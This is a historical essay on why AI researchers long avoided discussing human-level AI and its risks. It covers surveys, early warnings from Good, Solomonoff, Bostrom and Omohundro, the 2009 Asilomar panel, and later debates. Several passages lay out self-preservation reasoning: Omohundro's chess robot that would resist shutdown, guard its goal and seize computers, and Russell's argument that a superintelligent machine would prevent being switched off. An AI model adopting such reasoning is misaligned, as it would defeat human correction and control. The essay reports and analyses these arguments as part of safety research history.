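The AGI-09 survey is of little use for measuring how much researchers feared mainstream disapproval, because the awkward answer at that conference was that AGI would never arrive. Müller and Bostrom record that the survey was on paper and not anonymous, and one of the people collecting the answers had helped create the conference. The published charts identify respondents only by number, but the people running the survey knew who they were.

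No published account of AI@50 says whether the votes were anonymous. The devices probably hid each person's vote from the rest of the audience, though the organisers may have been able to trace it. Pressing a button was still much safer than standing up to speak, yet four in five voters put the full simulation of human intelligence more than fifty years away or ruled it out. This matches the field's modest public claims, so disbelief probably explains more of the silence about human-level AI than fear does, at least in that audience.

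Fear could still have kept the minority quiet. The 23 voters who expected success within fifty years made up 19% of the total, while Goertzel's guess was that 50 people, or only 2.5%, would be willing to discuss the subject at a large AI conference. The comparison is loose, because people can expect success without wanting to discuss it, and Goertzel offered his figure as a minimum. But the gap is consistent with many researchers keeping their expectations to themselves.

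A vote about dates also doesn't show who wanted to work on the problem. Of the 123 voters, 73 thought machines would eventually simulate human intelligence. A doctoral student who expected this in eighty years might still have wanted to start on it, or to study its consequences, and kept quiet to protect her career. A colleague who shared her forecast but had no interest in the subject would have voted the same way.

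Stigma may even have produced some of the disbelief. Students who never hear a respected teacher take human-level AI seriously will tend to think it impossible, and will sincerely say so even in a secret ballot. Surveys from 2010 onward can't correct for this, because some of the stigma had lifted by then and the technology had also improved.

Researchers may also have believed more than they admitted in 1972. In June of that year, ten prominent men from machine intelligence and related industries, Michie among them, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss threats to humanity from machines of human-level intelligence. They put off any action until machines were more capable. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of attitudes in that decade, argues that their claim that it was "too early" to speculate was disingenuous, and that they were partly protecting their funding. Motives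 are hard to prove from the archives, and some of them may have been sincere, since about half of those who answered Michie's question that year considered a takeover a negligible risk.

The anonymous replies of the most-cited authors in 2013 are more direct evidence of private opinion about danger. On average, respondents gave an 8% probability that machines able to do most human jobs would be "extremely bad" for humanity, defined in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe, and a further 13% that the effect would be bad on balance. Only 29 of the 100 replied, and a few very worried people can raise an average. But those who replied were among the most successful researchers in the field, and they treated the danger as a real possibility.

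## How the norm kept warnings about superhuman machines at the margin

The norm of modesty could have kept warnings about superhuman machines out of mainstream AI without anyone setting out to suppress them. The supposed mechanism is a chain of causes:

1. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible has no reason to listen to a warning about superhuman machines.
2. The norm made the possibility of human-level AI an unfit subject for serious discussion.
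3. Journals, referees and funding agencies therefore had no place for work that assumed it.
4. People who wanted to do such work did it outside universities.
5. AI researchers then distrusted the work because it came from outsiders.

Each step is plausible, but the history of the warnings supports some of them much better than others.

### Two warnings older than the norm

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, the statistician I. J. Good said that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

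His best-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which people usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he again expected an intelligence explosion that would leave people far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

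That condition is a warning, but Good opened the article by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He gave only about four of more than fifty pages to the machines' value. Most of the rest is about meaning, memory and networks of brain cells.

Good worked at Trinity College, Oxford, and at a national computer laboratory, so he was not an outsider. He found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. Russell reminded a later audience of this remark in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. AI's founders were still openly predicting human-level machines in 1965, so the norm cannot explain why people seldom made the point then. Accepting that such machines are possible evidently does not make people worry about them. Vinge took up the argument in 1993, and James Barrat wrote in a book extract on Gizmodo that discussions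 of AI and the Singularity rarely leave it out.

The Dartmouth veteran Ray Solomonoff put a similar idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists. He let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the amount spent on the machines each year:

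dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation means that money buys artificial scientists at the current price. The second means that the price falls faster when more scientists are working on computers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the price every four years, which makes A about 0.17. Combining the equations gives:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite in a finite time, however little anyone spends. If each year's money would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the human community at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. Cutting the spending by 90% only lengthens the wait to about 21 years.

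Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He estimated that computing power equal to that of 10,000 human brains cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million forty years later. His weakest assumption is that doubling the number of scientists halves the time to the next price cut. If each cut is harder than the last, as Robin Hanson later argued about improvements in general, the community has to keep growing just to maintain the same pace.

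Solomonoff worried about the speed of change, not about machines turning on people. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, fusion bombs and computers arriving in a single year, and pointed out that people had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines themselves would help by explaining new technologies and predicting the results of policies.

Solomonoff published this warning in *Human Systems Management*, a journal that few AI researchers would have had reason to read, and gave his business address as a post-office box in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The boom in expert systems was still on, and he complained that its commercial success had lured bright graduate students away from general theory. In 1985, better-paid work was enough to keep people off the subject, so his position at the margin is not clear evidence of the stigma.

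### A passage in the standard textbook

By 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published their textbook, the norm was well established. Near the end of the book, they recalled a David Lodge novel in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists, "What if you were right?", a question none of them seems to have considered. They wrote that asking AI researchers what would happen if they succeeded could cause similar confusion. They also noted that Hans Moravec and Edward Fredkin, another computer scientist, had suggested that humanity's survival might seem less important once humans had created a higher intelligence. They concluded that this was "something to think about, anyway."

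The passage appeared in the field's standard textbook and both authors prospered, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on the subject. But it was brief and half-joking, and contained nothing a student could work on. It was about people who might welcome their own replacement, and left out how a machine could escape control. By the 2010 edition, the book included Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine trying to prove a mathematical conjecture might consume the Earth to build more computers.

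The confusion that Russell and Norvig described also suggests that their colleagues had not thought about success, because people who had thought about it but were afraid to speak would more likely have changed the subject.

### Safety work that the mainstream accepted

In 1994, the AAAI's national conference accepted Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics*, a paper about machines that do harm. Weld and Etzioni borrowed the title from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and called the paper "a call to arms". They warned that society would reject autonomous programs unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. Their funders included the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation.

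In one of their examples, a user tells a program to free some disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, the user can give the program a condition that it must never make false, such as "every document is on the disk or on a backup tape". Each time the program considers an action, it checks whether the effects would break the condition. If they would, it has four options:

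- It can go ahead if the harmful effect was already true before it started.
- If the action does harm only in some circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances do not arise.
- It can take an extra step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the document to tape.
- It can reject the action and look for another plan.

In the example, the document still exists and deleting it always removes it, so the program must make a copy or find another plan. These conditions override the user's orders. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker kind, which requires the program to tidy up afterward unless that conflicts with an order.

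They assumed that the program knows everything relevant about its surroundings and that only the program changes them. A person also has to think of each harm in advance, which would be much harder with a machine that can invent plans nobody has imagined. Still, the disk program illustrates the problem Good had in mind, because it does what it was told in a way its user never wanted.

A professional magazine for computer scientists also published Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), on what the laws implied for information technology. Editors and referees could therefore accept science fiction, talk of harm and even a call to arms. Weld and Etzioni did not ask them to accept that human-level AI was possible, and this difference from other warnings is the best evidence that the premise kept those warnings out.

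But Weld and Etzioni also had an algorithm, and showed that its basic check ran quickly. Referees generally prefer papers that solve the problem they raise. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later published mathematics about superhuman agents in ordinary journals, which suggests that the lack of a result was at least as great an obstacle to publication as the premise of superhuman machines.

### Where the other warnings appeared

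In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIT Technology Review, the institute soon devoted itself to preventing catastrophe, but Yudkowsky's ideas attracted little interest at first. This fits the view that the norm kept such warnings at the margin, since Yudkowsky was self-taught and worked on the problem outside any university, partly with Peter Thiel's money.

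The institute also did some of the work for this subject that journals and funding agencies do for others. The $10,000 prize for Legg's thesis came from the Canadian Singularity Institute. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on a blog how suddenly a machine might outgrow human control, and the institute later published the exchange as a book. Without a record of rejected submissions, it is hard to know whether journals had turned such work away or never received it.

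Nick Bostrom fits this account less well because he was at Oxford University. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that superintelligence would raise problems quite different from those of existing automation. He replaced the park benches of his 1998 example with paperclips, imagining a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and he listed a mistake by well-meaning programmers as one way this could happen.

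Bostrom's paper ran to six pages in a volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. He belonged to the philosophy faculty, so his position at Oxford did little to bring the paper to the attention of people who wrote AI programs. The divide between philosophy and AI research limited the warning's reach more than the divide between universities and the outside world did.

Stephen Omohundro was a computer science professor before he founded Self-Aware Systems, a company in Palo Alto. He posted a paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, on his website in November 2007 (Omohundro, 2007) and spoke about it at the AGI conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008 (Omohundro, 2009). In the published version (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that a system with a harmless goal could still do harm.

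Omohundro used the example of a robot built to play chess. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If someone gives it a different goal, it will win fewer games, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

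This argument explains why the prisoner in Vinge's story would want to get out. But it applies only to a system that understands its own situation and plans to advance its goal in the wider world. Deep Blue only evaluated chess positions, so it could not have tried to avoid being switched off. The same year, Mark Waser objected on different grounds, arguing that highly capable machines would tend to behave ethically.

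The early follow-up to Omohundro's argument came largely from people already interested in the subject. The EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman on catastrophic risks, which the Singularity Institute published. Counting citations by year and field would show more precisely when other AI researchers noticed the argument.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI said the panel's remit included the prospect that computers would reach or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden, Alan Mackworth and Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had co-written the paper about the disk program. Vinge, Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky were not on the panel.

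The members worked by email and telephone for several months, then met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they had chosen the site partly because of the 1975 meeting. But the biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

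One group of members studied the pace of AI and fears of losing control, a second studied shorter-term problems, and a third studied ethics and law. The second group wanted more research on privacy, programs that can explain their reasoning, and how criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make better computer viruses. The third asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and how people would react to machines that imitated emotions.

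Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" on the panel about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted to define an intelligence explosion more clearly, since technical work could help establish how likely it was and what risks it carried.

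The group on pace and control recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable, but the interim report contains almost none of that explanation. It was also odd to reassure the public that something was unlikely when some of the panel's own members said it still needed a proper definition. A final report might have given the reasons, but three years later Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim one, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a book about the Singularity.

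The panel shows that leading researchers could discuss superhuman machines in 2009 with their society's approval. Members also presented the findings at a major international conference that July, according to IJCAI (2009). But they largely treated the danger as something that worried other people. AAAI asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the future, and Horvitz and Selman attributed those anxieties to the public, futurists, novels and films.

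Selman gave the clearest evidence that coming from outside the field counted against a warning. About five years after the panel, he recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings of risk had come "from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. He was speaking from memory, but he had co-chaired the panel and had no grievance to air. His remark doesn't settle whether the panel distrusted the warnings because they came from outsiders or because of what they claimed.

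### Other reasons for the neglect

Plain disbelief explains much of the panel's reaction. In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that, once machines could do most human jobs, machines far better than any person would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers among the most-cited AI authors were 5% and 50%. People from the AGI conferences answered 15% and 90%. Successful researchers therefore doubted a sudden intelligence explosion even when they could answer anonymously.

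But they did not rule out a slower rise. Russell made fun of the idea that we can ignore superhuman machines because they are far off. He imagined aliens emailing humanity that they will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sending an automatic reply that it is out of the office. The joke assumes that superhuman machines really are coming, which many researchers doubted.

It was also unclear what researchers could usefully do about the risks. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", but also that nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. He expected abstract analysis to be very shaky until researchers knew that. He thought culture was a larger obstacle than money, and that serious study of the risks would stay on the fringe until people took the prospect of human-level AI within their lifetimes more seriously.

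In 2000, Ng and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches how someone behaves and infers what they want. Russell later proposed that machines should learn human values this way. Few people connected the method with superhuman machines until more than ten years after the algorithms appeared, even though ordinary research could have addressed part of the problem. The norm may have contributed to this delay, since the people who knew the algorithms rarely discussed the danger.

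The early arguments were also weak in places. Good did not say how hard each improvement would be, and Solomonoff assumed that computers would keep getting cheaper indefinitely. In a review, Brundage (2015) called Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Researchers who had dismissed that literature were partly right about its quality. But arguments usually improve when referees and rivals criticize them, and AI researchers had given the warnings little such criticism.

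Many of the people giving the warnings were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and this association hurt their credibility. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called Bostrom arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher and described the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem" in which the ideas had formed. A professor who saw "Singularity" in an institute's name could reasonably expect promises of immortality and stop reading. This distrust could have arisen even if the field had talked freely about human-level AI.

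Disbelief probably explains most of the field's first reaction to the warnings. The norm against discussing human-level AI better explains why so few researchers then examined them, since tenured sceptics could have published refutations and hardly any did.

### How the barrier fell

Russell organised a panel called "What if We Succeed?", close to the question in his textbook, at the main international AI conference in 2013. In *The Future of AI*, he thanked the journal *Artificial Intelligence* for funding the panel. The subject had a mainstream venue and a little mainstream money a year before *Superintelligence* appeared.

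Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book in 2014. Ben Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that Bostrom had taken Yudkowsky's concepts and "wrapped them up in a very acceptable way", and that the book's readers included Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The same year, Horvitz started a study of AI and its effects that is meant to last a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he traced it to the Asilomar panel.

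Selman gave a more technical reason for his colleagues' change of mind. After more than fifty years, machines were beginning to see and hear. Researchers had developed many planning and reasoning methods that needed a description of the machine's surroundings, which vision and hearing systems could now supply. Neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, had succeeded with far more data and computing power. If he was right, his colleagues changed their minds mainly because they had new evidence about what machines could do, and Bostrom's book benefited from the timing.

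The arguments had changed less. Russell told his audience that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running, protect that goal and acquire resources, which is close to what Omohundro had said in Memphis. Russell had co-written the standard textbook and was speaking after the advances that Selman described, so it is impossible to say how much of the warmer reception was due to the speaker and how much to the evidence.

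In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, published an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Many prominent AI researchers signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. Selman said there was still no consensus on what to do. He thought it would be hard to restrict underlying technologies such as face recognition, and preferred to build safeguards into the machines. He suggested, among other things, provable limits on a system's behaviour, which Weld and Etzioni had tried to give a disk-cleaning program in 1994.

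## Was the modesty sound judgment or a costly taboo?

People arguing about the norm of modesty often conflate two questions. One is whether researchers in 1995 had reasonable beliefs about when human-level AI might arrive. This is a question of calibration, or how well the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. The other is whether researchers could say what they believed, and study what might follow from it, without suffering for it. A field can punish people for discussing its beliefs even when those beliefs are sensible. Open discussion also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Herbert Simon spoke freely in 1960 and was badly wrong.

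### A forecast of 10%

Suppose a researcher in 1995 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Her colleagues might later say she had worried about nothing if it didn't arrive, or had badly underestimated its chances if it did. Neither result would prove her wrong, because a 10% forecast allows for both.

To check her calibration, someone would need many of her forecasts. If she made 100 unrelated forecasts at 10%, about 10 should come true. A result of 7 or 13 would be unremarkable, but 40 would show that her probabilities were far too low. Asking 100 researchers about human-level AI is no substitute, because all of them are forecasting the same event.

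A single outcome is still some evidence about a forecast. It can discredit someone who was nearly certain, but it is little evidence against someone who was unsure. Suppose she had given the machine a 10% chance of arriving and a colleague had given it 50%. If it arrived, his forecast gave that result five times the probability hers did. If it did not, hers gave that result 1.8 times the probability his did (90% against 50%). A colleague who had said one in a thousand would do much worse if the machine arrived, since her forecast gave that result 100 times the probability his did.

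She could also have good reason to study what the machine would do even if she expected it not to arrive. Suppose she put the chance of disaster at one in ten if it came and nobody had prepared. The overall chance of disaster by 2025 was then 1%. Twenty researchers at $200,000 a year each would have cost $120 million over the thirty years. If their work removed a hundredth of the risk, it would have lowered the chance of disaster by one in 10,000. That would justify spending $120 million if the disaster would cost more than $1.2 trillion, and the loss of human control over the world would cost far more. The weakest number is the hundredth, since nobody in 1995 could show that twenty people would reduce the risk at all.

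Physicists had a similar exchange in 1939. Leo Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi achieved the reaction three years later, but that does not show that 10% was a bad estimate in 1939.

Stuart Russell, one of the AI researchers who has done most to get the dangers taken seriously, is cautious about dates. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of his 2019 book, quotes his estimate that superhuman AI is about eighty years away, which he called considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He wanted people to start work anyway, because one conceptual breakthrough could bring superhuman AI much sooner.

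### The case for the norm

A researcher looking back in 1990 would have found a long series of failed predictions about general machines and no workable route to one. The people most committed to the goal disagreed about whether to write down common sense by hand, reason in logic, model human psychology or build robots. Inflated promises had helped to bring on the AI winter, and younger colleagues were losing grants as a result. It therefore made sense to expect people to claim only what they could demonstrate. It also made sense to give little time to those who announced that they would build a mind, since nobody could check every such claim and most of the earlier ones had been wrong.

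Russell, a critic of the field's complacency, gives some of the best testimony for this view in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that the AI community learned its lesson when expert systems failed, became far more mathematical, and made connections with probability, statistics and control theory. He says that research during the AI winter that followed, including early work on what became deep learning, laid the groundwork for today's progress. His own AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by the time he wrote.

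The link between modern language models and the work of Fred Jelinek's speech group at IBM is especially clear. Training a modern model begins with much the same task, estimating which word is likely to come next, but uses neural networks and far more text. Researchers could work on this task for decades, and compare their results on shared tests, without any opinion about human-level AI.

But these successes support rigour more than silence. Researchers could have published error rates and discussed where the work might lead, just as a biologist can run careful experiments on one enzyme and say she hopes to cure cancer. Deep learning is also an awkward example for defenders of the norm, because mainstream AI researchers had dismissed neural networks too.

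A defender could reply that sponsors did not distinguish between stating an aim and promising to achieve it, so any talk of general machines put everyone's funding at risk. This is plausible for 1990 but less so for 2007, when Amazon and Netflix were using machine learning to recommend books and films and the field depended less on sceptical officials for its income.

### What the silence cost

A norm based on evidence would have penalised only rash forecasts. Researchers could have asked what would happen if they succeeded without making any forecast. Yet the field seems to have avoided this question too, according to AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research. Its chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Russell, says that the AI community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". Others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, took up that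 speculation instead.

The chapter gives no counts to support this history, and Russell had been making the same complaint for years. But he and Conitzer were writing for the field's main society, in a report by a presidential panel of 24 experienced researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). If they are right, the people who knew most about building AI left others with less expertise to think about its long-term effects.

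Silence also hid what researchers believed, whether they were skeptics or optimists. In 2016 a report from the hundred-year study that Eric Horvitz had started said that superhuman robots were probably impossible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book, Russell wrote that he knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers publicly taking this view. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and suspected that they were uniting against criticism.

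Ten years before the 2016 report, 41% of the voters at Dartmouth had already said "never", which suggests a simpler explanation. Some researchers had probably thought so for a long time but had no occasion to say it, because human-level AI was not seriously discussed. A student deciding in 2000 whether to spend a career on general intelligence would have wanted to know how many of her professors considered it impossible, and why.

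Researchers also did not properly test the arguments on either side. Russell lists several replies he had heard from well-known researchers, including that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Perhaps the most common was that people could always switch a machine off. Russell answered that a superintelligent machine would foresee this and prevent it, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off.

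Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker offered a better objection, that a machine would have no wish to survive or dominate unless somebody built one in. Russell replied, as Omohundro had, that survival is useful for almost any objective. Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell thought it might understand the trouble and be indifferent to it, since a self-driving car does not start refusing certain addresses as it becomes a better driver.

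Russell's replies are sound for a machine that plans far ahead in pursuit of one fixed objective. Whether a particular AI system works that way has to be tested by experiment. But very little in this exchange depended on the technology of 2019. In 1951 Alan Turing had already mentioned switching the machine off, though without much faith in it. Leading researchers could have had the same argument in 1995, and the sceptics among them might then have found better answers by 2019.

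### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that such worry is unhelpful as well as premature, since nobody can plan sensibly for crowded Martian cities without knowing how people will live there, and anyone who tries is neglecting problems closer to home. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* also complained of neglected present problems in discussing Russell's book, arguing that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about algorithms that treat people unjustly.

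Russell answered that the right time to start working on a danger depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison described the wrong problem. Companies and governments were already spending enormous sums on more capable AI, so a closer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

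The second answer is better. Engineers who know an asteroid's orbit can calculate what deflecting it would take, but researchers in 1995 did not know when a superhuman machine would come, how it would work, or whether anyone could build it. Russell's comparison to a trip to Mars also did not fit yet, since very little money was going into general machines.

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that in 1960 Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the problem of machines that pursue badly chosen objectives, and that it was still unsolved. They meant this as a reason to work on the problem, but a sceptic could take those 56 years without a solution as a sign that nobody could make progress until such machines existed.

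In 1995, the twenty imaginary researchers could have worked out why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. Omohundro made that argument in 2008 without using any discovery made after 1995. They could also have developed ways for a program to infer what people want by watching them, as Ng and Russell did in 2000. And they could have trained students and started a journal, so that more people understood the subject when funding arrived in 2015.

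Researchers in 1995 could not have tested anything on a language model, or guessed how people would control one. The AAAI chapter describes training a system to choose the response that most resembles what a wise and peaceful person, such as Gandhi, might say. Conitzer and Russell remark that even in 2020 most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea. They also call today's methods extremely brittle. Researchers in 1995 would more likely have prepared for a program made of explicit rules, and a proof about such a program has almost no bearing on a network with billions of learned weights.

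*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the subject, finds that scepticism about the early warnings was reasonable because no formal framework or observations supported them. It dates the start of formal work to the 2000s.

The Singularity Institute's work gives a rough idea of what an earlier start might have produced. From 2000 its staff, who could ignore the academic norm, spent years on the theory of safe superhuman machines. The methods that companies now use to train language models seem to draw little on that theory. But the institute was small and isolated, and a group with university posts, good students and hostile referees might have done better. An earlier start would probably have saved some years of argument and trained more people. It is much less likely to have produced a technique ready for use in 2023.

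### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone hears it and so knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

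He expected no event to do the same for human-level AI. Someone who cannot see how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Russell gives a similar example. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called hopes of atomic power "moonshine". Szilard read about it the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

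These stories are good evidence against confidence that something is far off. But people retell them because the experts were wrong, and nobody retells the many cases in which an expert correctly said something was far off. The history of AI also has opposite examples, such as Simon's forecasts, which were false alarms. People who have heard several false alarms have some reason not to act on the next one.

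Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Hector Levesque's test of ambiguous pronouns.

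Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's talk of distant dates was not based on a real forecast and was mostly what the audience wanted to hear. A kinder explanation for the silence is that careful people dislike guessing in public. A person can also reasonably doubt that dozens of hard problems will all be solved soon while being unsure about each one. Even so, experts should not be nearly certain about the next thirty years if they struggle to say what will be impossible in the next two.

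Prominent researchers publicly warned about the dangers of AI in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and said in interviews that the technology he had helped create now frightened him. He said he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter in March asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) records that hundreds of other prominent people signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

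Fear probably does not explain Hinton and Bengio's earlier silence, since they had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and could speak freely. They seem to have changed their minds because language models had become much better than they expected. LeCun saw the same models and was not persuaded.

But Hinton's old forecast of thirty to fifty years was a reason for somebody to start work, because that is not long to solve a problem that had been open since 1960. Like many of his colleagues, he seems to have thought a distant date made it acceptable to leave the subject alone, and a more accurate date would not have corrected that mistake.

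Yudkowsky was right that no sign would settle the matter, but he may have underestimated how much easier speaking out could become. According to the AAAI chapter, many leading academics have recently broken with the field's aversion to speculation and signed statements such as the March letter. They did so while their colleagues still disputed whether there was any danger.

### Opinion after the norm weakened

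In a survey for AAAI's March 2025 report, 76% of the 475 researchers who responded thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Journalists and policy writers used the 76% figure as evidence that AGI was remote, but the question was only about current approaches and gave no date. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within ten years could also have answered "very unlikely".

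Most respondents (77%) also preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. None of this implies they found the goal absurd. The chapter on robots, chaired by Alan Mackworth, says there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to machines with human-level abilities or beyond. Twenty years earlier, Mackworth had recalled colleagues who were embarrassed even to call themselves AI researchers.

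The academics surveyed were much more doubtful than the heads of AI companies. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University on a likely reason, which is that people optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies using them. O hEigeartaigh thought the subject deserved planning even if the companies' dates were much too early. He added that talk of superhuman AI still set off an "immune reaction" because it sounded like science fiction.

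By then some critics thought the field needed more of that reaction. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) argued that belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory. Both, he wrote, offer a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, hidden truths that only believers grasp, and a hope of salvation. When OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations in the summer of 2025, he wrote, believers pushed back their predicted dates. He thought the idea was drawing money from more practical uses of AI and giving people an excuse to postpone hard political work. Heaven admitted that the analogy was imperfect and did not dismiss the technical results.

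His charge is fair against people whom no result could discourage. But a reasonable forecaster also moves a date after a disappointment. The researcher who gave a 10% chance by 2025 should lower her probability for the next few years if progress stalls and raise it if progress speeds up. Whether the charge is fair to believers in general depends on whether they ever lower their estimates. The comparison to heaven also explains why people would want to believe in AGI, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

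*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) has the opposite target. It classifies the kinds of doubt about AI risk, compares them with other forms of scientific scepticism, and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. It has a similar weakness, because diagnosing sceptics' motives does not answer any good arguments they have.

Heaven's point about money is stronger. In the 1990s, a researcher who talked about human-level AI might lose a grant, while in 2025 a company could use such talk to raise billions. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Barfield that companies also use warnings as marketing, by presenting a product as so dangerous that only they can be trusted with it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. People who profit from a forecast deserve closer questioning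 than Shane Legg did as a doctoral student, so the case for public scepticism is better now than it was then.

Sceptics can also claim too much. In July 2025 Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to make superhuman machines safe. It may have described the evidence fairly, but the Wright brothers' example suggests that a lack of evidence that a technology is close is a poor reason to expect plenty of time.

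Prominent figures in the field also disagreed about dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AGI could come as early as 2026, and in February 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards it were "coming into view", as Barfield reports. LeCun said the same month that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Brookings quotes an earlier remark in which he expected general intelligence to take years and perhaps decades. All three were publicly discussing a subject that Legg had called almost taboo in 2008.

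### Judging 1995 from 2026

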